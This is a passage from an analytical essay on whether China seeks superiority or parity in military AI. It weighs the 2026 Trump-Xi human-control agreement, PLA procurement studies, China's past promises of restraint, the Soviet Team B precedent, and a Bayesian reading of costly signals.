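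Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would include a single drone's choice of target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The last version would allow machines to choose every target in an invasion, as long as a president had ordered it.

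China's account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not mention military decisions, and neither its report nor Reuters's mentions a written text of the agreement. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

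Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, because China has called for human control of weapons since 2021. Or Xi may have repeated his usual position on human control, and Bessent may have reported it as something more specific. In either case, the agreement is too loose to stop China or the United States from building any particular weapon.

An earlier agreement was firmer and narrower, covering one clearly defined decision. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the White House put this in a written statement. The White House also said that the two leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. That phrase is almost identical to one in China's 2021 paper, so American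 officials were willing to accept Chinese wording when it carried no specific commitment.

Practical arrangements may matter more than these formulas. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such channels are useful whether a country wants equality or leadership, because either way it wants to avoid a war started by a malfunctioning drone.

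China also gains from American reluctance, because while Washington refuses global rules on AI, Beijing can propose them without having to show that it would obey them. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Intelligentised warfare

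The PLA divides its modernisation into mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. Mechanisation gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatisation links them through data networks, so a ship can fire at a target that only an aircraft can see. Intelligentisation (智能化) adds AI to sort the data, suggest or make decisions, and steer unmanned weapons. Intelligentised warfare (智能化战争) is warfare in which all of this is normal.

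Chinese military writers describe such a war as a clash between whole operational systems. A ship may need a satellite, a data link and a command post to find a distant target for its missile, so an attacker could make the missile useless by jamming the link. System destruction warfare, as described in Work's account of Chinese strategy, is based on this idea. AI could help an attacker search large amounts of data for the links whose loss would do the most damage, and then attack them faster than human staff could.

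The concept of "assassin's mace" weapons (杀手锏), which offset a stronger opponent's advantages, rests on similar reasoning. An AI system that blinded American sensors would be an assassin's mace even if American AI were better in every other respect. Military parity therefore does not require both sides to have the same systems. For example, the PLA could offset a two-year lag in its language models with good enough radar-jamming software.

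Some of the army's preparations are set out in official policy. Xi told the Party congress in 2017 to speed up military intelligentisation, and in 2022 he called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment among the military uses of AI. These texts bind officials but are very general, and they do not specify when a machine may fire or how far ahead of the United States the PLA should be.

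Most detailed ideas about how to fight come from officers and academics, who are often trying to persuade their superiors. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that a country could catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, and could also catch up gradually in informatisation. But with intelligentisation, he thought, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and a lot of imagination would be useless or even harmful, and that hasty adoption would bring confusion and disorder.

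Foreign analysts can make the PLA sound desperate for AI by quoting only Hu, or sceptical by quoting only Li and Du. Neither article set policy. Hu's is closer to what the leadership later said, but anyone who wanted a bigger research budget could have made his argument for speed. Operational orders and the military's strategic guidelines would be stronger evidence of the PLA's position, but they are largely secret.

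### The Lancaster study of 140 articles

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, covers a broader sample of this writing. Its researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. They found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. They reviewed every article and used software to count words. Most of the articles' authors belonged to Chinese military institutes, universities and companies.

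The United States appeared in 90 of the 140 articles and was mentioned more often than all other countries combined. The articles treated it both as a rival to measure China against and as a model to copy. The first, from 1988, described American software for helping managers make decisions and advised China to study it with some urgency. Chinese interest then stayed very low until 2015.

Interest rose after two events. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset", a plan to use new technology to keep America's military lead. Work, who later warned that China wanted superiority, was one of its main architects. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Hu co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, which explains how AlphaGo worked and what an army might do with similar technology.

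The White House published two reports on AI policy in 2016, and China's State Council issued a national AI plan in 2017. The Lancaster study interprets the plan as a swift imitation of the United States and cites analysts who found many similarities between the documents. The timing is consistent with imitation, but China would probably have issued a plan eventually, and the study also notes that some Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016.

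The researchers found that Chinese writers admired American AI and concentrated on catching up with it rather than overtaking it, "at least for now". Wang Li, who worked at a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Some writers even thought China lagged behind Israel and Russia in using military AI.

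Like official talk of catching up, this fits all three readings as long as China is behind. Some writers also had a reason to exaggerate. An engineer at a defence company who describes a dangerous gap is making a case for new contracts, much as American contractors do when they describe China.

The PLA's term for intelligentised warfare, 智能化战争, contains 智能 but not 军事, so the researchers' search would have missed an article with only that phrase in its title. Their sample also ends in 2022, before Chinese companies had released any of their well-known language models. They used only public articles and accept that these do not represent the military's official position.

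### What the PLA orders

The PLA's purchases are better evidence of its preparations than articles are, because it has to spend money on them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied the PLA's public procurement records three times.

The first study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), covered nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It sorted them into categories of use, including autonomous vehicles, surveillance, maintenance and logistics, electronic warfare, training, command and target recognition. The PLA was working on undersea vehicles and surveillance, an area where the United States has long been stronger. It was also investing more in radar and information operations to jam and blind American sensors and networks, which PLA leaders considered especially vulnerable. These contracts closely match what Chinese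 officers write about attacking an opponent's system.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins defence contracts. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for defence work. Traditional defence suppliers still led, but research institutions and newer private companies also played an important part. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one award, 338 won more than one, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. If each award had a single winner, those 338 won nearly five each on average.

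Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 such contracts in two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that lets many sensors and weapons at sea share targets. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones quickly and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

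In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined requests for proposals, in which military offices describe what they want before choosing a supplier. They concentrated on command, communications, computing, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and found that the PLA wanted AI in every domain of warfare. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, their later analysis of three years of requests covers unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence, deepfake tools, decision-making systems, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

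| Study | Records | Period | What they can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Harnessed Lightning* | nearly 350 contracts | 2020 | what the PLA and defence companies bought |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | January 2023 to December 2024 | who won the work |
| Probasco and colleagues | thousands of requests for proposals | January 2023 to December 2024 | what military offices wanted |

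None of these records shows that a system works. An office may request an autonomous swarm and receive a poor prototype or nothing. A count of contracts also gives a small software study the same weight as a fleet of drones. The public list presumably omits the most sensitive programmes, so it may cover routine equipment better than the weapons that would matter most in a war. The totals also cannot show which country is ahead, because the studies do not compare them with an equivalent count of American contracts.

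The requests do reveal a weakness, because the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American processors. CSET concludes that looser export controls would help the PLA develop military AI. That is reasonable where the PLA needs such chips, but many of its projects, such as recognising ships in satellite images, probably require far less computing power than a frontier model.

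CSET also writes that China's top leaders believe closer cooperation with civilian industry will let the PLA "match and eventually surpass" American military capabilities. If they do, that directly supports the reading that China seeks superiority. But a list of purchases cannot establish what leaders believe. Xi's public goal is for the PLA to be "world-class" by the middle of the century, which does not require it to surpass the American military.

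### Where words and preparations conflict

China's promise not to join an arms race is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and the Lancaster articles describe Chinese policy in almost those terms. The white paper says China follows worldwide military trends, which in AI are largely American. Beijing can avoid contradicting itself only by defining an arms race as something other countries start.

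The procurement records conflict less with China's declared restraint on absolute advantage. Nothing in them suggests a lead so great that the United States could not defend itself. Many of the orders, such as those for jamming sensors, would suit a country defending itself as well as one seeking superiority, as would the missiles in Work's account.

The United States also combines restraint with preparation. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban them. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, mainly to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. In a single interview, Bessent praised the agreement on human control and then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A country content with parity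 would also talk of restraint while developing new weapons, so this behaviour does not prove that China wants superiority, any more than it proves that the United States does.

A real breach is most likely over human control. In its 2021 paper, China asks countries to try to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time. But the Chinese and US militaries plan to jam each other's communications, and a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to stop. *Harnessed Lightning* suggests that the PLA may respond to the weakness of its own networks by putting AI on the weapons themselves, so that they need little or no human help. A designer could program such a drone to return home when it loses contact, which would honour the promise but let an enemy defeat it with a jammer. Nobody could call off a drone that carried on with its attack, though it would be more useful in a war.

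## How earlier declarations of limited aims compare with later conduct

China has previously promised restraint over reefs, nuclear weapons, foreign bases and its currency, and enough time has passed to compare those promises with its conduct. It has kept some of them and appears to have broken others. In several cases, whether it kept the promise depends on the meaning of a word that Beijing never defined.

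### The Spratly Islands

The Spratly Islands are reefs and islets in the South China Sea that China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim. In late 2013 China began piling sand onto the seven reefs it held there, and then built on them. On 25 September 2015, at the White House with Barack Obama, Xi said that this construction did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization", as Lawfare quotes him.

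Xi was answering Obama's complaint about the militarisation of disputed areas, and Reuters' *Xi denies China turning artificial islands into military bases* (2015) treated his answer as a denial of any plan for military strongholds. The remark surprised many American officials. Xi spoke through an interpreter (White House, 2015), but Chinese officials have since defended the remark without disputing the translation.

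By the end of 2016, three of the reefs had runways about 3,000 metres long, and satellite images from CSIS showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven. In 2018, American news media, citing US intelligence, reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. In 2022, the admiral in charge of US forces in the region said that China had fully militarised at least those three.

China denies that it broke a promise. In June 2015, three months before Xi spoke, the foreign ministry said that the construction was mainly for civilian use but would also meet the needs of military defence. When the guns appeared, the defence ministry called them self-defence and said that a man with an armed stranger at his front door would at least get his slingshot ready. Officials also say that it is American naval patrols that militarise the sea.

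This explanation is consistent with the June statement, but it makes Xi's promise almost meaningless. If weapons on a country's own territory are defensive, and China regards the Spratlys as its own territory, nothing it puts there can count as militarisation. Alternatively, Xi may have meant what he said and then changed course. The US Navy sent a destroyer past one of the reefs a month later, and in July 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the area. But the first long runway was nearly finished when he made the promise, so at least some of the preparation came before either event.

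### Nuclear forces at the "minimum level"

China's defence white paper of July 2019 said the country kept its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". Officials had used similar words for years, and still do.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 and about 600 at the start of 2025. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos across three fields in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon also raised its estimate of China's intermediate-range missile launchers from 250 to 300 in a year.

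China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nuclear-armed countries had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026. China's share is around 6 percent, based on the 2025 figure.

In January 2022 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear arsenal and said that it was modernising for safety and reliability. That is hard to believe, because the stockpile has doubled. Chinese specialists argue more plausibly that American missile defences and precision weapons have raised the number of warheads China needs.

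Suppose China wants 50 warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike. If half its warheads would survive and nothing could stop them, it needs 100. If only a fifth would survive and defences would stop half of those, it needs 500. China's goal would be the same in both cases, and it could honestly call either arsenal the minimum. A foreign government therefore cannot use the word "minimum" to predict an upper limit on the size of China's forces.

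China has kept a related promise for 62 years. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It kept this promise during border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969. But China has not come close to losing a major war since making the promise, so we don't know whether it would keep it if it did.

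China used to keep its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. This supported its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because a surprise attack would have been slow to prepare. According to a SIPRI assessment quoted in The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026), China may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles. It could be preparing to fire back as soon as it detects an attack, which the promise allows, but the same readiness would also let it strike first.

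### Bases abroad

In its 2000 defence white paper, China said it did not station troops or "set up military bases in any foreign country". For years its diplomats presented this as a difference of principle between China and the older powers.

In November 2015 China confirmed that it was negotiating with Djibouti, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and in August 2017 it opened a naval base there. Officials call it a 保障基地, or "support base", though in English they prefer "logistical support facility". They explain that Chinese warships have patrolled against pirates in the Gulf of Aden since 2008 and needed somewhere to rest and resupply. That need was real, and the United States, France and Japan already had bases there. In April 2025 China and Cambodia opened a joint support and training centre at the Cambodian naval base of Ream. Both governments deny that Ream is a Chinese base.

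The 2000 statement was in the present tense. It was true at the time and contained no promise about 2017. China had few overseas interests in 2000, and a base would have been expensive and of little use. Once China had ships, workers and investments around the Indian Ocean, it dropped the principle within a few years. Ghiselli and Hall described this kind of change in their 2026 letter, in which conduct shifts with power while the stated goals stay the same.

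### The disappearance of Made in China 2025

Beijing announced an ambition in its manufacturing plan, Made in China 2025, and later stopped talking about it. The State Council issued the plan in May 2015. It covered ten industries, including chips, robots, ships and electric cars, and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials by 2025. By 2049 China was to enter "the front ranks of the world's manufacturing powers" (进入世界制造强国前列). Like the AI targets of 2017, this wording leaves room for other countries in the same position.

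In 2018 the first Trump administration cited Made in China 2025 when it imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. That summer, news agencies reported that officials had told Chinese state media to stop using the plan's name, and in March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature. Chinese officials said foreigners had misread the plan. They said its targets were only guidance for companies and that it treated foreign firms equally.

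The state's semiconductor fund still raised about 204 billion yuan in a second round in 2019, and the 2021 Five-Year Plan promoted most of the same industries under other names. Foreign alarm had changed what officials said but had little effect on what they funded. So if Beijing dropped the phrase "world-leading" from its AI documents next year, that would be poor evidence that it had settled for parity.

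China doesn't always become less outspoken under pressure, though. Its March 2026 Five-Year Plan used openly competitive language about AI after more than three years of American chip controls.

### The promise not to devalue

China kept its promise not to devalue the renminbi during the Asian financial crisis. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea let their currencies collapse in 1997, which made their exports much cheaper than China's. Many investors expected China to follow, which could have set off another round of devaluations. At his first press conference as premier, on 19 March 1998, Zhu Rongji said the renminbi could not be devalued (人民币不能贬值).

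China held the exchange rate at about 8.28 yuan to the dollar until July 2005, when it raised the yuan's value by about 2 percent. Keeping the promise hurt China's exports, which had grown by about a fifth in 1997 but hardly grew at all in 1998.

Chinese leaders described the decision not to devalue as an act of responsibility towards their neighbours, and it was also in China's interest. A devaluation would have endangered Hong Kong's fixed exchange rate months after the territory's return to Chinese rule. Many Chinese exporters also relied on imported parts, which would have become more expensive. China's controls on moving money abroad made its own exchange rate easier to defend.

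### Why these cases give no success rate

The percentage of promises broken can't be reliably calculated from news reports, because journalists cover broken promises more than kept ones. For example, a government might make 100 promises of restraint and break ten. If journalists write about all ten but only two of the 90 it keeps, someone who collects cases from the news will find 12 promises, ten of them broken, and conclude that the government breaks five out of six rather than one in ten.

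The Spratlys are well known because China's conduct there disappointed people, while few articles cover cases of restraint, such as a base that China didn't build. To estimate how often China keeps its promises of restraint, a researcher would have to list every such statement in one document, such as the 2000 white paper, before looking up the outcomes, and then check them all. The researcher would also have to decide whether a promise that officials repeat every year counts once or 20 times. Many promises are also easy to keep because the government never wanted to do what it ruled out.

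Anyone could check China's promise about its currency against the exchange rate every morning, so a breach would have been obvious within hours. No agreed measure existed for "militarisation" or the "minimum level", so China could add missiles and warheads while repeating the same words. Three cases are too few to prove that precise wording makes China keep its promises, and the currency promise also suited China and lasted only a few years. But a vague statement gives a foreign government little to rely on, even when the speaker is sincere. Like the "minimum level", China's promise to stay out of an AI arms race has no agreed measure.

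The Djibouti base also suggests that a country's statements of restraint don't last long when its position is changing quickly, as China's is in AI.

### Cars, batteries and ships

China has already caught up in some industries, including electric cars, so we can look at what it did next. The national government began paying people to buy electric cars in 2009 and stopped at the end of 2022, when electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up about a quarter of new car sales. The next year China overtook Japan as the world's largest car exporter. Some support continued in other forms. In 2023 the government extended a tax break for buyers to the end of 2027, at half the rate for the last two years, and in 2024 it began paying people to trade in old cars. But in October 2025 the Party's proposals for the next Five-Year Plan left electric cars off the list of emerging industries to promote, though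 the three previous plans had included them.

Chinese battery makers also lost some protection once they were ahead. From 2015, carmakers qualified for subsidies only if they used batteries from a government list of approved suppliers, which left out the leading South Korean companies. The government abolished the list in 2019, by which time the Chinese company CATL was the world's largest maker of car batteries. In December 2024 it cut the tax rebate on exported batteries from 13 to 9 percent. Although it was spending less on the industry, it began to guard China's lead seven months later by restricting exports of the technology for making some battery materials.

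China has eased off least in shipbuilding. It passed South Korea as the largest shipbuilder around 2010, and by 2024 its yards were completing more than half of the world's tonnage. After the slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the government directed its support to a list of stronger yards, and in 2019 it merged the two biggest state-owned groups. Some of these yards also build warships, which gives the state a reason to support them regardless of the tanker market.

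China did not stop at parity in any of these industries, as supporters of the superiority reading can fairly point out. But this is weak evidence about AI, because companies have their own reasons to continue. A carmaker that has caught up with Toyota still has factories to fill and loans to repay, and dozens of Chinese rivals would take its customers if it slowed down. Mayors also want to keep the jobs. China would probably have gone past parity in cars even if nobody in Beijing had wanted it to. The government's own support for an industry is better evidence of its aims, and its support for carmakers has shrunk.

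Leading in cars is also less dangerous than leading in weapons. Germany may lose jobs to Chinese carmakers, but they don't threaten its ability to defend itself. A government might therefore be happy to dominate the car market and still prefer a stable balance in military AI, where a lead could frighten its rival into acting first. The state is also the main customer for military AI, so in theory it could stop ordering it, though the Soviet Union seldom used the same power over its missile factories.

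### Brezhnev at Tula

The closest foreign parallel to China's statements about AI is the Soviet Union's claim in the 1970s that it wanted only equality in nuclear arms. In a speech in Tula on 18 January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became president, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called it absurd to say that his country was "striving for superiority in armaments with the aim of delivering the first strike" (*Brezhnev Speech*, 1977, official English text).

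That sentence denies only one reason for wanting superiority. A country that wanted more missiles than its rival to feel safe, or to get its way in disputes, could have said the same truthfully. But Brezhnev went on to say, more broadly, that Soviet defences should be sufficient to deter an attack, and that his policy was to reduce arms, not to seek superiority in them. He later said in Time's *An Interview with Brezhnev* that "we are not seeking military superiority over the West, we do not need it".

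Brezhnev also complained at Tula that Western intelligence agencies misrepresented Soviet policy in "thick reports." The most famous of these was a few weeks old and came from Team B, a group of outside experts whom the director of the CIA had asked in 1976 to check the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the group, and Paul Nitze, who had written about declaratory and action policy in the 1950s, advised it.

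Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority in every branch of its armed forces and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Its report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), accuses the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and so also regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. Team B also thought the agencies relied too much on what satellites could photograph and too little on what Soviet officers wrote.

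The same report describes Soviet leaders as assessing the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and political power, and acting cautiously when it was unfavourable but taking more risks when it improved. Rush Doshi later applied nearly the same theory to China. Team B thought that the change had already begun and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The two sides of the dispute were closer than this suggests. A summary of the agencies' views in State Department records says they thought the Soviet Union did not aim at "long-term equilibrium" and wanted to keep increasing its power. By Team B's account, the agencies accepted that Moscow would have liked superiority but believed that it considered the goal unrealistic and wasn't actively pursuing it. A Senate committee later reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode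 Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. It accepted some of Team B's criticisms but found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The panel's organisers had deliberately chosen people known for a sombre view of the Soviet threat.

### What the Soviet records show

Nobody could settle the argument at the time, but researchers gained access to some Soviet records after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the arms industry to the Party's Central Committee. The papers show that American agencies had greatly overestimated Soviet missiles, especially after Team B's criticism.

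| | American estimates | Soviet records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the improved missiles tested from 1977 | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
| Strength of missile silos, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | 1,500 at most |
| Warheads on land-based long-range missiles | about 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500, planned for the whole of the 1980s |

Accuracy here means the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. It mattered because only a very close hit would destroy an American missile in its concrete silo. In the late 1970s American officials feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in one attack. Podvig calculates that Soviet forces barely reached that ability in 1991, about ten years after American intelligence said they had it.

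He also finds that the Soviet Union focused mostly on being able to strike back. It developed mobile missiles carried on trucks and trains, and redesigned missile electronics to withstand radiation. It considered guided warheads, which would have been far more accurate, but never put them on the missiles it deployed in those years. A government planning a first strike would hardly have given them up. Podvig concludes that the inertia of the arms industry drove most of the build-up, though he doesn't rule out that Moscow wanted an advantage.

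### What the officials said afterwards

John Hines, a former American army officer and defence analyst, interviewed retired Soviet generals, scientists and Party officials in the early 1990s. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) reports that they admitted the Soviet Union had been trying to gain superiority. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had built computer models of war for the General Staff, believed that the leadership tried to get ahead after reaching parity in the early 1970s. He said it made parity official policy only after 1985. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviet Union had sought superiority "just as the U.S." did.

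On this evidence, Brezhnev's narrow denial at Tula was probably true and his broad one was false. Team B was right that Moscow wanted superiority but wrong about much of its motive. Hines found that Soviet strategists did not expect to win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. They thought parity was unstable, because a more accurate missile could upset it within a few years, and that only a clear Soviet lead would be safe. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, retell a general's story about a 1972 exercise in which officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and he asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

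Soviet arms factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, partly because managers feared unemployment if they stopped. Brezhnev disliked offending any of the arms makers, and at one point the Soviet Union had 12 long-range missile programmes under way at once. In 1976 he put Dmitrii Ustinov, the most powerful figure in the arms industry, in charge of the defence ministry. A senior officer said the military felt that "the enemy" had taken over.

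These interviews have weaknesses. The officials were remembering events up to 25 years old, and the officers among them had reason to blame industry for the waste. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office sponsored a version of the study, was not persuaded that the arms makers had decided the size of the force. Tsygichko was a specialist who worked several levels below the leadership, so his account of what it wanted is only his belief. Kataev was also among Hines's interviewees, so Hines's findings and Podvig's are not fully independent.

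The two also disagree about whether the Soviet Union sought superiority. Podvig sees no effort in the missile programme to go beyond rough equality, but the officials say there was one. The records are better evidence of what the factories planned to build than of why, which the interviews explain better if we trust the officials' memories. Both could be right if Soviet leaders wanted superiority in a general way but let industry decide the numbers.

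The Soviet case makes it harder to tell whether China seeks superiority or equal standing. Soviet leaders sought superiority mainly for defense, because they did not believe equality would last. A defensive Chinese government might want a lead in AI as a safety margin for the same reason.

The Soviet case also weakens a test that seems natural for AI, whether China slows down when the United States does. Some of Carter's officials expected American restraint to encourage Soviet restraint. Hines thinks the Soviet Union would probably have continued its build-up regardless, both to get ahead and to keep its factories busy. If China kept expanding its AI programmes during an American pause, officials in Washington would probably take this as proof that Beijing wanted to dominate. But the expansion might equally mean that nobody in Beijing wanted to tell Huawei or a provincial governor to stop.

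## Evidence that would tell the readings apart

Evidence can distinguish between the two readings of China's aims, equal standing and superiority, only if it is more likely under one than the other. Most of what analysts now cite fails this test, because China would have to catch up first in either case, and it hasn't yet. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

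### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under equal standing ÷ probability of the evidence under superiority)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst sets aside the application-first reading and thinks the other two are equally likely. The probabilities in this table are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

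| Evidence | Probability under equal standing | Probability under superiority | Likelihood ratio | Equal standing rises or falls from 0.50 to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi gives a speech disclaiming dominance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.53 |
| China accepts an inspected limit on compute | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.86 |
| China refuses such a limit | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The speech is weak evidence for either reading, because a government seeking superiority would probably give it too. Accepting the limit would be strong evidence that China wants only equality. A China with that aim would still refuse seven times out of ten, but one seeking superiority would accept far less often. Because refusal is likely under both readings, it would be only slight evidence that China seeks superiority.

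The same few offices approve all such speeches, so the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. If the speeches were independent, ten of them would raise the estimate to 76 percent. The estimate also depends on the starting point. Someone who initially gave equal standing a 20 percent chance would move to 22 percent after one speech and to 60 percent after China accepted the limit.

The 0.05 probability that a Chinese government seeking superiority would accept the limit depends on where negotiators set it. If they capped both countries at the level American companies have already reached, the cap would stop the Americans and let China catch up. A Chinese government that wanted superiority might gladly sign, catch up under the agreement and then leave it. If we raise its probability of accepting to 0.25, a Chinese signature raises the probability of the equal-standing reading only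 from 0.50 to 0.55.

### Cooperation from a rising power

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why a rising country's promises are hard to use as evidence of its intentions. While the country is weak, stronger countries can punish it for causing trouble, so it has to cooperate whatever its aims. If its aims are hostile, it has another reason to behave well, because early opposition could stop its rise. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the existing order, and American observers still couldn't tell whether it was content with that order or waiting to challenge it.

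A rising country's threats can show how much it cares about a dispute, because a country that cares little can back down and avoid a dangerous war. One that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger. By this logic, foreigners can learn more from China's threats over Taiwan than from its assurances about AI.

AI could make credible assurances even harder to give. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two problems that apply equally to China. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a government whose AI has made it far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could agree to the penalty, wait, and then break its word. The type shift problem is that even a sincere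 promise may not hold, because a government's aims can change when new leaders take over or when existing leaders start to want more as more becomes possible.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that a government with different aims would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by spending resources up front, as when they mobilise troops. An honest government that ties its hands loses nothing, because it never breaks the commitment, but sunk costs fall on honest and dishonest governments alike.

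CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies this idea to AI and adds two more kinds of signal, following Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Installment costs fall due over time, as they would if a government agreed to continuing checks on its AI systems or to an account of the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs are up-front payments that the sender can later earn back. CSET's example is investment in interpretable AI models, which may eventually prove useful in their own right. Its other examples include national policy statements and votes in international bodies for tied hands, and licensing rules and expensive test facilities for sunk costs.

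How informative these signals are about China's aims depends on how much more a government with the wrong aims would sacrifice to send them, not on their expense alone. A test facility costs the same whether a government wants safe AI or a winning weapon, and either government would want to know whether its models work. China's chip factories are enormously expensive, but all three readings predict them, so they don't help distinguish the readings.

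Public promises also constrain China only weakly. Yoder points out that a nationalist public has little reason to punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival, and that experiments find weaker penalties for broken assurances than for empty threats, or none at all. In a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents thought the United States aimed to contain China's development. People who believe that would be unlikely to punish Xi for overtaking the United States after saying he wouldn't. Allies can sometimes punish a broken promise by leaving, but China has few allies.

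The remaining signals, such as inspection or an arms control agreement, are harder for a government to accept. Yoder argues that an agreement is convincing only if it favours the other side, because a hostile government would also sign one that improved its own position. But a peaceful government also has reason to refuse an agreement that leaves it exposed. China might refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to AI parity, too. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre could learn about military software or police surveillance, which the Party would want to keep secret even if it had no wish to lead the world. For these reasons, the illustrative probability of acceptance is only 0.3 under the equal-standing reading.

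### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Governments don't necessarily pay attention to the signals that theorists recommend. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union.

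Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, and often gave another leader's private remarks, tone of voice and mood more weight than his country's weapons. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues drew conclusions from Hitler's private assurances. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims had changed. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled that when he briefed the president he had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and he himself had not.

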